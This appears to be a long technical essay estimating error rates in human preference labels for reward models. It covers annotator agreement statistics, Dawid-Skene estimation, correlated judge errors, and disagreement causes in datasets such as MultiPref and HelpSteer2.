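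The annotators may have judged something that the reward doesn't capture, like the contractors who penalised dying in *Montezuma's Revenge*. For example, they might have preferred a movement that looked controlled, while the reward added up points at every step. Ties are another possible explanation. The datasets can record two clips as equally good, and that label contradicts any difference in reward, however small. Yang and colleagues don't say how they counted ties.

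If the reward correctly showed which behaviour was better, 60 percent of the labels were wrong, and a learner that trusted them should have learned to do the task badly. Reversing every label would have left only 40 percent wrong. Yet Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 on the dataset with 60 percent contradictions and 89 on the other, and an older method scored 76 and 75, respectively. Not every method scored well, as a third scored only 4.5 and 14.4. The high scores don't prove that the labels were good, because Yang and colleagues' method also learned partly by imitating the recorded behaviour on this task.

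Elsewhere in the same paper, Yang and colleagues flip up to 20 percent of artificial labels and call the result evidence of robustness under "realistic supervision". Their own measurement for human labels was far from 20 percent, so either that rate isn't realistic for such tasks or the measurement isn't an error rate in the same sense.

The backflip experiment raises a similar doubt. Cheng and colleagues recruited five students from unrelated fields and told them only that the robot should learn to do backflips. They report an error rate of nearly 40 percent, meaning the share of the students' choices that contradicted the experts' reward function. If that percentage is based on the 100 labels used in training, it has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

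A robot trained on these labels with Cheng and colleagues' method nevertheless learned to do consecutive backflips. If 40 percent of the labels had been wrong at random, 100 of them would have been about as informative as four clean ones, by the rough formula. Four comparisons seem very few for learning a backflip, even with a method that filters out suspect labels. More likely, many of the contradictions were in pairs where the choice hardly mattered, or the students noticed something useful that the reward function didn't measure. Christiano and colleagues had chosen the backflip to demonstrate learning without a reward function, so a reward function written for it is an odd standard for judging people's labels.

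Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that real human noise may differ from the noise in the benchmark's simulated teachers, and they call for models closer to human noise. The contradictions reported so far can't be used to set the flip rate in such a model, because they combine careless mistakes, close calls and disagreements about the goal.

### A rule of thumb for language models

Some training methods for language models need a noise rate as an input. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), for instance, corrects DPO's loss for an assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) offers the rule of thumb that 0.05 to 0.2 "covers most real annotation noise levels", with no measurement or reference beside it. The range resembles the values in the robotics simulations, but that doesn't show where it came from.

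The rule is hard to reconcile with the claim that 20 to 40 percent of preference labels are noisy. Both ranges supposedly describe ordinary data, yet they overlap only at 20 percent. Both could be right if they referred to different kinds of noise. A range of 5 to 20 percent is too low to include the chance variation in the Bradley-Terry model, which alone came to 20 to 30 percent in Gao and colleagues' simulation, but it could be reasonable for annotators' slips beyond that variation. The 5 to 10 percent that Ibarz and colleagues measured would fall within this range if people make about as many slips with text as with video clips.

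*Similarity as Reward Alignment* shows how easily a disagreement rate can be mistaken for an error rate. Right after claiming that 10 percent label error causes trouble, it states that realistic disagreement rates among human labelers are around 25 percent. It correctly calls the second figure disagreement, but a reader will naturally conclude that real labels contain two and a half times as much error as the first figure.

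## What error rate does a given level of agreement imply?

If two annotators disagree 25 percent of the time, then under the simplest assumptions about 15 percent of their labels would be wrong, not 25 percent, because one wrong label is enough to make them disagree. But the same disagreement rate could also occur with no wrong labels, or with far more than 25 percent of the labels wrong.

### Two annotators who err independently

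Suppose that every pair has one correct label and that Ana and Ben each pick the wrong one with probability $e$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

The equation has a second solution, $1-e$, for annotators who are usually wrong, and agreement alone can't rule it out. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, note that two annotators who always give the wrong answer to a two-way question agree perfectly.

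The 81 percent agreement on MT-Bench implies an error rate of about 11 percent, and InstructGPT's 73 percent agreement implies about 16 percent. Agreement of 63 percent would imply an error rate of 24.5 percent. Conversely, an error rate of 20 percent implies 68 percent agreement, and an error rate of 40 percent implies 52 percent agreement, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

When errors are rare, the error rate is about half the disagreement rate. Gao and colleagues' method of subtracting the agreement rate from 100 percent therefore overstates the error rate in this simple case. Disagreement of 20 to 40 percent between two people would correspond to error rates of 11 to 28 percent.

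### Comparing annotators with an expert or a majority

If an annotator is compared with an expert who is never wrong, every disagreement is the annotator's mistake, so the error rate is $1-A$. Agreement of 81 percent would then mean that 19 percent of the annotator's labels are wrong.

Real experts also make mistakes. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, warn that treating a senior clinician as infallible biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. If an annotator errs with probability $e$ and the expert errs independently with probability $f$, they disagree at a rate of $e(1-f)+f(1-e)$. An annotator who is wrong 10 percent of the time will seem to be wrong 14 percent of the time if the expert is wrong 5 percent of the time. In *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished, one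 listener checked the labels of 197 clips. All seven labellers contradicted the listener on three of them, and replaying those clips showed that the labellers were right.

A majority vote may look like a better standard. The 90 percent match between individual labelers and the majority on MT-Bench seems to confirm an error rate of about 11 percent. But this figure adds almost no information. If two or three people vote on a question with two options, and an even split counts as half a match, their average agreement with the majority is always

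$$M = \frac{1+A}{2},$$

whatever caused them to disagree. For $A = 81$ percent this gives 90.5 percent. For the follow-up questions, where two labelers agreed 82 percent of the time, it gives 91 percent, exactly the figure that Zheng and colleagues report.

### What ties do to the estimate

With a tie as a third option, two annotators can both be wrong and still disagree. If a mistaken annotator is equally likely to choose either wrong option, then

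$$A = (1-e)^2 + \frac{e^2}{2},$$

and the 63 percent agreement on MT-Bench with ties included implies an error rate of about 22 percent. Many of these "errors" would consist of one person calling a tie where another had a slight preference.

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found much the same pattern as MT-Bench when six people judged 120 pairs of answers. After excluding one person who agreed less with the rest, it found that 63 percent of disagreements were between a tie and a choice of one side. When two people both chose a side, their Cohen's kappa averaged 0.68. If each side wins about equally often, kappa equals $2A-1$, or $(1-2e)^2$ in the simple model, so 0.68 corresponds to an error rate of about 9 percent. Excluding the sixth person probably lowered this estimate somewhat.

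Neither the 9 percent nor the 22 percent figure applies to a dataset whose annotators had to choose a side. By the earlier coin-toss estimate, MT-Bench's annotators would have disagreed about 29 percent of the time if forced to choose, which implies an error rate of about 18 percent.

### When some pairs are harder than others

The simple formula also assumes that annotators are equally likely to mislabel any pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats it as more realistic to assume that mistakes are more common on close pairs, as they are in the Bradley-Terry model.

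This makes the formula's estimate too low. In the earlier example, with flip rates of 2 percent on the easy half of a dataset and 38 percent on the hard half, two annotators agree 74.5 percent of the time. From that agreement rate, the formula gives an error rate of 15 percent, but the true average is 20 percent.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, consider an extreme case in which annotators always agree on easy items and toss a coin on hard ones. With two equally common labels, kappa estimates the share of easy items. Agreement of 81 percent means a kappa of 0.62, so 62 percent of the items are easy and 38 percent are hard. If each hard item has a correct label, half of the coin tosses are wrong, and the error rate is 19 percent, the same as the disagreement rate.

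These two cases are the limits of what is possible when annotators err independently on each pair and are never more likely to be wrong than right:

| Agreement | Error rate if all pairs are equally hard | Error rate if all errors are coin tosses on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 11% | 19% |
| 75% | 15% | 25% |
| 73% | 16% | 27% |
| 68% | 20% | 32% |
| 60% | 28% | 40% |
| 52% | 40% | 48% |

Subtracting agreement from 100 gives the right-hand column. Gao and colleagues' conversion would therefore be correct for two human annotators if they never erred on easy pairs and guessed on all the others. But it's doubtful whether a pair that leaves everyone guessing has a correct label. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman would keep such items out of test sets, because nobody can yet determine the right answer.

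### Errors and differences in taste

Now suppose that nobody makes a mistake, but on every pair 75 percent of people prefer one response and 25 percent prefer the other. Two people chosen at random agree with probability

$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625.$$

If instead every pair has a correct label and annotators flip 25 percent of the labels at random, two annotators also agree 62.5 percent of the time. The flip rate is zero in one case and 25 percent in the other. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because even unlimited data of this kind couldn't distinguish the two explanations. Asking 100 different people about each pair wouldn't help, since the votes would split about 75 to 25 in both cases.

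Asking the same people again would help distinguish stable tastes from random slips. If the minority labels come from a stable taste for short answers, the people who have it will choose the short answer both times, so test-retest agreement would be 100 percent. If the minority labels are random slips, each person will repeat their choice only 62.5 percent of the time.

The 68 percent test-retest agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies a slip rate of 20 percent on each occasion, if the changed answers were independent slips. On the same assumption, the rate would be 15 percent for judgments that people had first rated "much better" and 29 percent for those they had rated "slightly better". The sample is small, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 31 percent. The estimate also counts any move to "about the same" as a reversal. The assumption of independent slips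 may not hold, because people may remember their first answer or change their minds for good reasons.

Retests also miss mistakes that people repeat. Someone who believes that three times nine is 28 will mislabel the same arithmetic prompt on every retest. Researchers can detect such errors directly by using prompts with answers that anyone can check, but an error rate for arithmetic may not apply to judgments of travel blogs.

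Experts can cover more kinds of prompts and can say whether a disputed pair involves a factual mistake or a matter of taste. They should also examine some pairs on which the annotators agreed, because both annotators can be wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two annotators who are each 80 percent accurate will both be wrong on 4 percent of two-way questions, even if their errors are independent.

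### Estimating each annotator's error rate

If several people label the same pairs and the dataset records who gave each label, researchers can estimate how reliable each person is without knowing the correct labels. Suppose that Ana and Ben agree on 86 percent of pairs, Ana and Carla on 77 percent, and Ben and Carla on 74 percent. If their errors are independent and equally likely whichever response is better, then for any two of them

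$$2A_{12}-1 = (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2).$$

Combining the three agreement rates isolates Ana's error rate:

$$(1-2e_{\text{Ana}})^2 = \frac{0.72 \times 0.54}{0.48} = 0.81, \qquad e_{\text{Ana}} = 0.05.$$

The same calculation gives 10 percent for Ben and 20 percent for Carla. Two annotators wouldn't be enough, because a single agreement rate can't determine two error rates.

The general method is the Dawid-Skene model, which Dawid and Skene developed for patient records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). It assumes that each item has a hidden true answer and that each annotator has a confusion matrix, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes as the probabilities of that annotator's responses for each possible true answer. An algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, often the majority vote, and uses it to estimate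 each annotator's error rates. It then uses those rates to weight the votes and improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

The most probable answer under the model can differ from the majority vote. In an example by Passonneau and Carpenter, two annotators choose a category that applies to 20 percent of items, and a third, more accurate annotator chooses the category that applies to the other 80 percent. The model assigns the third annotator's answer a probability of 89 percent.

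Walter and Irwig applied the method to three radiologists who looked for thickening of the lung lining in X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. They estimated that the radiologists missed 23.5 to 35.6 percent of the true cases. Estimates that relied on majority opinion were much lower, at 14.5 to 25 percent. The method's estimates had large standard errors, of 11 to 17 percentage points, because few of the men had the condition.

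All of this assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption and accepts that it simplifies reality, though the model has proved very useful. With three annotators and a two-way choice, the general model has seven unknowns and seven independent counts to estimate them from, so no counts are left to test the assumption. Adding a fourth annotator leaves six spare counts for testing it.

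The model also can't distinguish error from differences in taste. If people split 75 to 25 on every pair because their tastes differ, it will estimate a 25 percent error rate for everyone. If tastes follow a consistent pattern, its estimates may make people with minority tastes look unreliable.

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so there are no other votes to compare. Cao and colleagues adapt the Dawid-Skene idea to this situation by letting the language model in training take the place of the other annotators. If the model gives the labeled winner a probability $p$ of being truly better, and the annotator's reliability is $\eta$, the probability that the label is correct is

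$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$

If an annotator's reliability is 0.9 and the model gives the labeled winner a 20 percent chance, $w$ is 0.69. The annotator's new reliability is the average of $w$ over all their labels.

Cao and colleagues prove that this procedure finds an annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities match the true ones. In practice the model learns those probabilities from the same noisy labels, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the estimated reliabilities are right.

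### Mistakes that annotators share

Annotators who are all impressed by long answers will sometimes make the same mistake. Their agreement then goes up, and any error rate calculated from it goes down. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of two equally accurate annotators, the agreement rate is

$$A = 1 - 2e(1-e)(1-\rho).$$

If annotators' errors are uncorrelated, 81 percent agreement implies an error rate of 11 percent. The implied rate rises to 14 percent at a correlation of 0.21 and to 32 percent at 0.56. Uneven difficulty across items is one source of this correlation, but a shared bias can push the error rate above even the values in the table's right-hand column.

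Those two correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which compared the errors of LLM judges on preference pairs. The lower is the average for ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The higher is for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right on 91 to 93 percent of the pairs in RewardBench, a test set for reward models. These three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula above, two such judges would agree about 94 percent of the time. Someone who assumed their errors were independent would estimate their error rate at about 3 percent, when it was about 8 percent.

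The gap was larger on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset, where the same three judges averaged 71 percent accuracy with an error correlation of 0.60, so the independence formula would give an error rate of about 9 percent instead of 29 percent. However, when three capable judges from different companies all contradict a reference label, the label may be wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10 percent of the reference labels barely changed the correlation among their ten open-model judges, but this doesn't rule out systematic errors in the labels.

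Statistical methods that assume independence can't fix correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority of 100 human answers as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Across four datasets, Dawid-Skene and similar methods recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy that the panel lost through correlated errors, even when given the correct answers.

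People seem to share fewer errors than models do. Kohli estimates that on the three sentence datasets, the nine models were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while the human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8. These datasets don't contain preference labels, so the human figures can't supply a value of $\rho$ for MT-Bench. *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for labels from people and models, considers two explanations for agreement, a correct label or a bias the judges share, and updates the probability of each as new judgments arrive.

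### What a reward model's accuracy implies

A reward model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong. If the model picks the truly better response with probability $a$, and its errors are independent of the annotators' errors, the share of labels that it matches is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

A match rate of 65 percent, close to that of Meta's reward models, fits an error rate of 10 percent and a model that is right 69 percent of the time. It also fits an error rate of 30 percent and a model that is right 88 percent of the time. The second combination is possible because a model can average out random errors and become more accurate than its training labels. The label-flipping results in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* are consistent with this.

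The match rate does set an upper limit on the error rate under this assumption. If fewer than half of the labels are wrong, even a perfect model can match only the correct ones, so $m$ can't exceed $1-e$ and the error rate can't exceed $1-m$. A match rate of 65 percent allows an error rate of at most 35 percent, and Gao and colleagues present this maximum, which they get by subtraction, as an estimate. The limit holds for every model tested on the same labels, so the model with the highest match rate gives the lowest limit. The safety model's match rate of 94.3 percent on Meta's most distinct pairs would put the error rate there below 6 percent.

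The limit fails if the model has learned the annotators' mistakes. If annotators wrongly chose the longer response on 30 percent of pairs, a model that always chose the same responses as the annotators would match every label, and $1-m$ would be zero. Testing on held-out pairs doesn't prevent this when the same annotators labeled them.

A weaker limit needs no assumption of independence. Every wrong label either contradicts the model or matches a mistake by the model, so

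$$e \le (1-m) + (1-a).$$

By the same reasoning, the error rate must be at least $a-m$. If researchers knew that a model was right on 90 percent of a set of pairs and matched 65 percent of the labels, between 25 and 45 percent of the labels would have to be wrong. But to know $a$, they would need the correct answers for at least a sample of the same pairs, and they could then count the wrong labels in that sample.

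## How often do annotators agree in public preference datasets?

Two annotators usually agree 60 to 80 percent of the time when they have to choose between two responses or when researchers exclude ties. If annotators make errors independently and all pairs are equally hard, this range corresponds to error rates of about 11 to 28 percent. But some published figures don't compare two annotators with each other, and others come from data after researchers had removed disputed pairs.

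### What the published figures compare

OpenAI measured agreement on summaries of Reddit posts twice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports that two freelancers choosing the best of four summaries picked the same one 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), contractors trained by the research team compared pairs of summaries and agreed with one another on 72 percent of the pairs. For InstructGPT, contractors who had passed OpenAI's screening test agreed 72.6 percent of the time, and a second group hired without the test agreed 77.3 percent of the time.

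The available figure for HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dialogues, compares Anthropic's researchers with its crowd workers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that the two groups agreed about 63 percent of the time on roughly 320 examples. They called this poor but suspected that the examples were unrepresentative, because their reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

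Dubois and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, compared one crowd worker with the majority of three others and found 66 percent agreement. If workers err independently, a majority of three is at least as reliable as one person, so two individual workers would agree no more often than that. Suppose each worker errs at the same rate $e$ on every pair. The majority's error rate $m$ and its agreement $M$ with a fourth worker are then

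$$m = 3e^2 - 2e^3, \qquad 2M - 1 = (1-2e)(1-2m).$$

For $M = 66$ percent, the error rate is 26 percent, and two workers would agree only 62 percent of the time.

Agreement is also low in safety data. For *BeaverTails* (2023), crowd workers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Two workers agreed on the more helpful answer 62.4 percent of the time and on the more harmless one 60.9 percent of the time. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports 69.0 and 66.5 percent for the same two questions on a different set of responses. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) has 166,800 preference labels, some with separate ratings for helpfulness and safety and others with one overall choice.

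Some of the more recent figures are higher. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data automatically, reports that people agreed nearly 80 percent of the time on 300 random samples. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people relabeled pairs that already had human-verified labels. Without help from a language model, they matched the original labels 81 percent of the time on one measure and 76 percent on another. Labels that combined a language model, human guidance and retrieved examples matched 93 and 84 percent of the time. A procedure that resembles the original one tends to reproduce its results, including its mistakes, so the higher match rates don't prove that the assisted labels were more accurate.

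The last column of the table gives the error rate from the simple formula. The last two rows come from Zhang and colleagues, and *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) provides a comparison between trained staff and members of the public.

| Dataset or source | Annotators and sample | Options and ties | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Freelancers | Best of four | 46% | – |
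| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Trained contractors | Best of two, ties left out | 72% | 17% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Researchers | Best of two, ties left out | 73% | 16% |
| InstructGPT | Screened contractors | Ranking of 4 to 9 responses | 72.6% | 16% |
| InstructGPT | Unscreened contractors | Not comparable with certainty | 77.3% | 13% |
| Bai and colleagues, HH-RLHF | Researchers and crowd workers, about 320 pairs | Best of two, no ties, weakest preferences dropped | About 63% | 25% |
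| Dubois and colleagues | One of 16 crowd workers against a majority of three | Best of two, no ties | 66% | 26% |
| *BeaverTails* | Crowd workers, 361,903 comparisons | Helpfulness and harmlessness separately | 62.4% and 60.9% | 25% and 27% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowd workers | Helpfulness and safety separately | 69.0% and 66.5% | 19% and 21% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowd workers | One overall preference | 61.7% | 26% |
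| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | Trained staff and the public, 209 pairs | Better, same or worse | 70% | 17% |
| *TaP* | 300 samples | Preference scores | Nearly 80% | 11% |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | New human labels against verified ones | Preference between responses | 81% and 76% | 11% and 14% |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | 189 annotators, 10,000 pairs, four per pair | Strong or slight preference, or a tie | Kappa 0.268 | – |
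| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 annotators, 12,000 pairs, three to five per pair | Score of 1 to 5 for each response | Kappa 0.389 | – |

The 25 percent error estimate assumes that Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers were equally accurate. If the researchers had made no mistakes, the crowd workers would have been wrong on 37 percent of the HH-RLHF examples.

One result on the Reddit summaries helps test the assumption that all pairs are equally hard. Stiennon and colleagues found that single contractors agreed with researchers 72 percent of the time on a subset of the data, while the majority choice of three contractors agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time. If every pair were equally hard, combining three labels should have raised agreement to about 78 percent. If annotators disagreed only because they guessed at random on hard pairs, combining labels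 would have left agreement at 72 percent. The observed 77 percent is much closer to the first prediction, so the implied error rate of 17 percent is probably not far off for this dataset, provided that its pairs have correct answers. Stable differences in taste could produce the same result.

The two kappa values can't be converted in this way because kappa depends on how often each answer occurs. In an extreme example from *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checking a benchmark agreed on 97.75 percent of one set of judgments, but their kappa was −0.010. Both had chosen one answer nearly every time, so the agreement expected by chance was 97.77 percent. On another question in the same check, agreement was 99.25 percent and kappa was 0.985. The values for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are also weighted, so a disagreement between opposite strong preferences lowers kappa more than one between a slight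 preference and a tie.

Agreement rates calculated from a downloaded dataset may be too high. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes the validation set of HelpSteer3, which has 5,950 individual annotations on 2,017 pairs covering code, science, other languages and general questions. The dataset's developers removed annotations with high disagreement before releasing it, so nobody can recover the original agreement rate from the public files. The first release of HelpSteer2 also left out disputed examples, which Zhang and colleagues restored for their analysis. Selection can also happen before annotation begins, as when Dubois and colleagues tested 34 crowd workers and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers more than 70 percent of the time.

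### What people disagreed about in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Zhang and colleagues call a pair "diverging" if its annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a strong preference. By this definition, about 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

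These percentages rise with the number of annotators per pair, because each additional annotator is another chance for a dissenting vote, so they are higher than the rate at which two people disagree. If four annotators each erred independently on 15 percent of pairs, at least one would dissent on 48 percent of pairs, while any two would disagree on about a quarter.

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. The percentages below add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes.

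| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
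| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |

One unclear prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are sensible readings of the request. The causes of disagreement also reflect where the prompts came from. Refusals were a common cause in MultiPref and a rare one in HelpSteer2, probably because part of MultiPref comes from Anthropic's collection of harmful requests.

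Errors in a response are the category closest to a labeling mistake. Multiplying each dataset's share of diverging pairs by the share that involved errors gives

$$0.39 \times 0.14 \approx 5.5\%, \qquad 0.24 \times 0.24 \approx 5.8\%.$$

In both datasets, about one pair in eighteen had a dispute that involved an error in a response. With so few pairs classified, the true share could easily be half or nearly twice as large.

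This calculation doesn't measure the share of wrong labels. Two annotators can both notice an error and disagree about how much it matters. A dispute that looks like a matter of format can also involve an annotator misreading a response. Most importantly, the calculation misses every mistake that annotators shared. For example, Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowd workers often preferred responses with broken web links.

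### Whether a dissenting label is an error

Because they attribute most disagreement to taste and unclear prompts, Zhang and colleagues object to treating it as simple noise. For Cao and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, it works as noise in any algorithm that looks for one shared preference. Suppose that three-quarters of annotators prefer the short answer to the question about necklaces. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on all their labels will learn a score gap of

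$$s_{\text{short}} - s_{\text{long}} = \log\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 1.1,$$

whether the other quarter likes long answers or pressed the wrong button. Either way, the minority labels make the model less sure of the majority's choice.

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues give some support to both positions. They trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref, once on all the labels and once on only the majority label for each pair. The models predicted individual annotators' choices with 64.8 and 66.3 percent accuracy respectively, so discarding the minority labels did no harm. A model designed to represent disagreement by predicting a range of scores for each response reached 66.4 percent. Modelling disagreement therefore brought no measurable benefit for an algorithm that only has to pick the more popular response.

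But the ordinary models did no better than chance at identifying pairs on which people had strongly opposed preferences. They scored between 0.44 and 0.49, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model that represents disagreement scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

An LLM judge that fails to recognise when annotators disagree can affect how developers rank their models. Zhang and colleagues tested one on MultiPref and found that it declared a winner on 74 percent of pairs where annotators preferred different responses, about as often as on pairs where they agreed. When annotators were divided over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse, the judge favoured the compliant response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent of the time. It would therefore mark down a model for following a developer's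 policy of refusing whenever some users think it should.

Whether a dissenting label counts as an error also depends on why the developer is asking people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the developers' own judgment from those who provide evidence and those who have authority to decide. Stiennon and colleagues treated their contractors largely as an extension of themselves, keeping only those who agreed with the researchers often enough. On that view, a dissenting contractor has made a mistake. Bai and colleagues let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* regards as collecting evidence. Dissent then shows that the evidence is mixed. If annotators have authority, a dissenting label is no more an error than a vote for a losing candidate.

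Researchers on the summarisation project agreed with one another about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80 percent on the easiest, but about 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Many of their disagreements may therefore have come from oversights or different readings of the instructions, which discussion can fix. However, the discussed comparisons were probably not a random sample, and colleagues may give way to one another without being persuaded.

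One pair of summaries, which Stiennon and colleagues picked out for its difficulty, shows how hard it can be to tell error from taste. In the original post, a bride whose mother left when she was 14 worries that she will cry while trying on wedding dresses and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary says that she has doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party. The other says that she thinks she will turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers consider the first inaccurate, because she never says she has such doubts, and the second accurate but incomplete. Four contractors chose the first and three chose the second. The four may have missed the mistake, or they may have made a defensible choice, since the instructions ranked capturing the essence of a post above accuracy.

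Stiennon and colleagues also tried removing the labels most likely to be wrong. Leaving out contractors with poor agreement didn't improve their reward model, and leaving out labels given with low confidence made it worse. Even if many of the low-confidence labels were wrong, as a group they still contained useful information.

### How often people contradict themselves

Differences in taste can't explain why one person gives different answers to the same question. In the October 2026 retest described earlier, people repeated 68 percent of their choices, including 73.9 percent when their first preference was strong and 58.6 percent when it was slight. The 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11, so it could be due to chance, though it fits the finding that close pairs produce more disagreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excludes the slight preferences from testing as too inconsistent,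 which leaves 291 of its 673 clear choices.

The pairs in that study were also unusual. In each pair, one answer used the person's stored information and the other didn't. From 100 pairs per person, software selected the 15 in which this information made the greatest difference. People may have less settled views on how much a chatbot should use what it knows about them than on which of two summaries is better, so the 68 percent figure may not apply to ordinary preference data.

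The contractors who compared Reddit summaries for Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another 72 percent of the time. If annotators' slips are independent, people should on average agree with themselves at least as often as with others on the same pairs, because differences between people can only add to the disagreement. The contractors' test-retest agreement must therefore have been about 72 percent or higher, so a lower figure can't apply to this dataset.

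In an April 2026 analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases in which one annotator had rated very similar items. They counted a case as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale, which was true of 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent). The median annotator in PRISM was inconsistent in 56 percent of their cases, far above the overall 20 percent, presumably because annotators who contributed many cases were more consistent than the rest.

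Ghafouri and colleagues attributed only four of the 44 inconsistent ratings of identical content in PRISM to inattention or confusion. In one of these, an annotator gave scores of 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the user's question. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk as ones where the annotator had no real opinion. Because they classified only inconsistent ratings, these proportions don't show how common carelessness or missing opinions are in the dataset as a whole.

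PluriHarms asks people how harmful a request is. Its annotators never saw the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. In 16.7 percent of cases, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5 percent for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, 22 percent for questions about finding weaknesses in software, and 24 percent for requests to override the safety systems of a nuclear reactor. One person rated one of the reactor requests at 100 and the other at 0.

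The reactor requests may not be equivalent, though. One is for a way to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other is for a plan to maximise power output. Annotators rated the first 80 on average and the second 65, so as a group they seem to have thought the first was more dangerous. Some of the apparent inconsistency may therefore reflect a real difference in meaning. This doesn't explain the inconsistency in the software questions, whose average ratings were only one point apart.

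In PluriHarms, more inconsistent annotators also tended to give lower harm ratings. Annotators with below-average inconsistency rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the others did, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise. Part of the pattern could come from the scale, because an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

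None of this gives a flip rate for preference labels, because both datasets contain scores for single items. If an annotator rates a response 60 one day and 80 the next, their choice between it and another response changes only if the other response's score is between 60 and 80. A difference of 15 points could reverse many choices between similar responses but almost none between a good response and a terrible one.

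### Why the figures differ

Agreement rates vary partly because annotators answer different questions. In BeaverTails, crowd workers agreed 81.7 percent of the time on whether a single answer was safe, but only 60.9 percent of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. Corrected for chance, these are kappas of about 0.63 and 0.22. When both answers are plainly unsafe, choosing the less harmful one requires a finer judgment than calling either one unsafe.

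Asking for a single judgment that covers several qualities also lowers agreement. For Safe RLHF, crowd workers relabeled responses from the project's first round with one overall preference instead of separate judgments of helpfulness and safety. Agreement was 61.7 percent, down from 69.0 percent for helpfulness and 66.5 percent for safety. Inspectors who checked a tenth of the work approved at least 90 percent of the separate judgments but fewer than 80 percent of the overall ones. Workers can agree about which response is more helpful and which is safer, yet still choose differently when they have to weigh one quality against the other.

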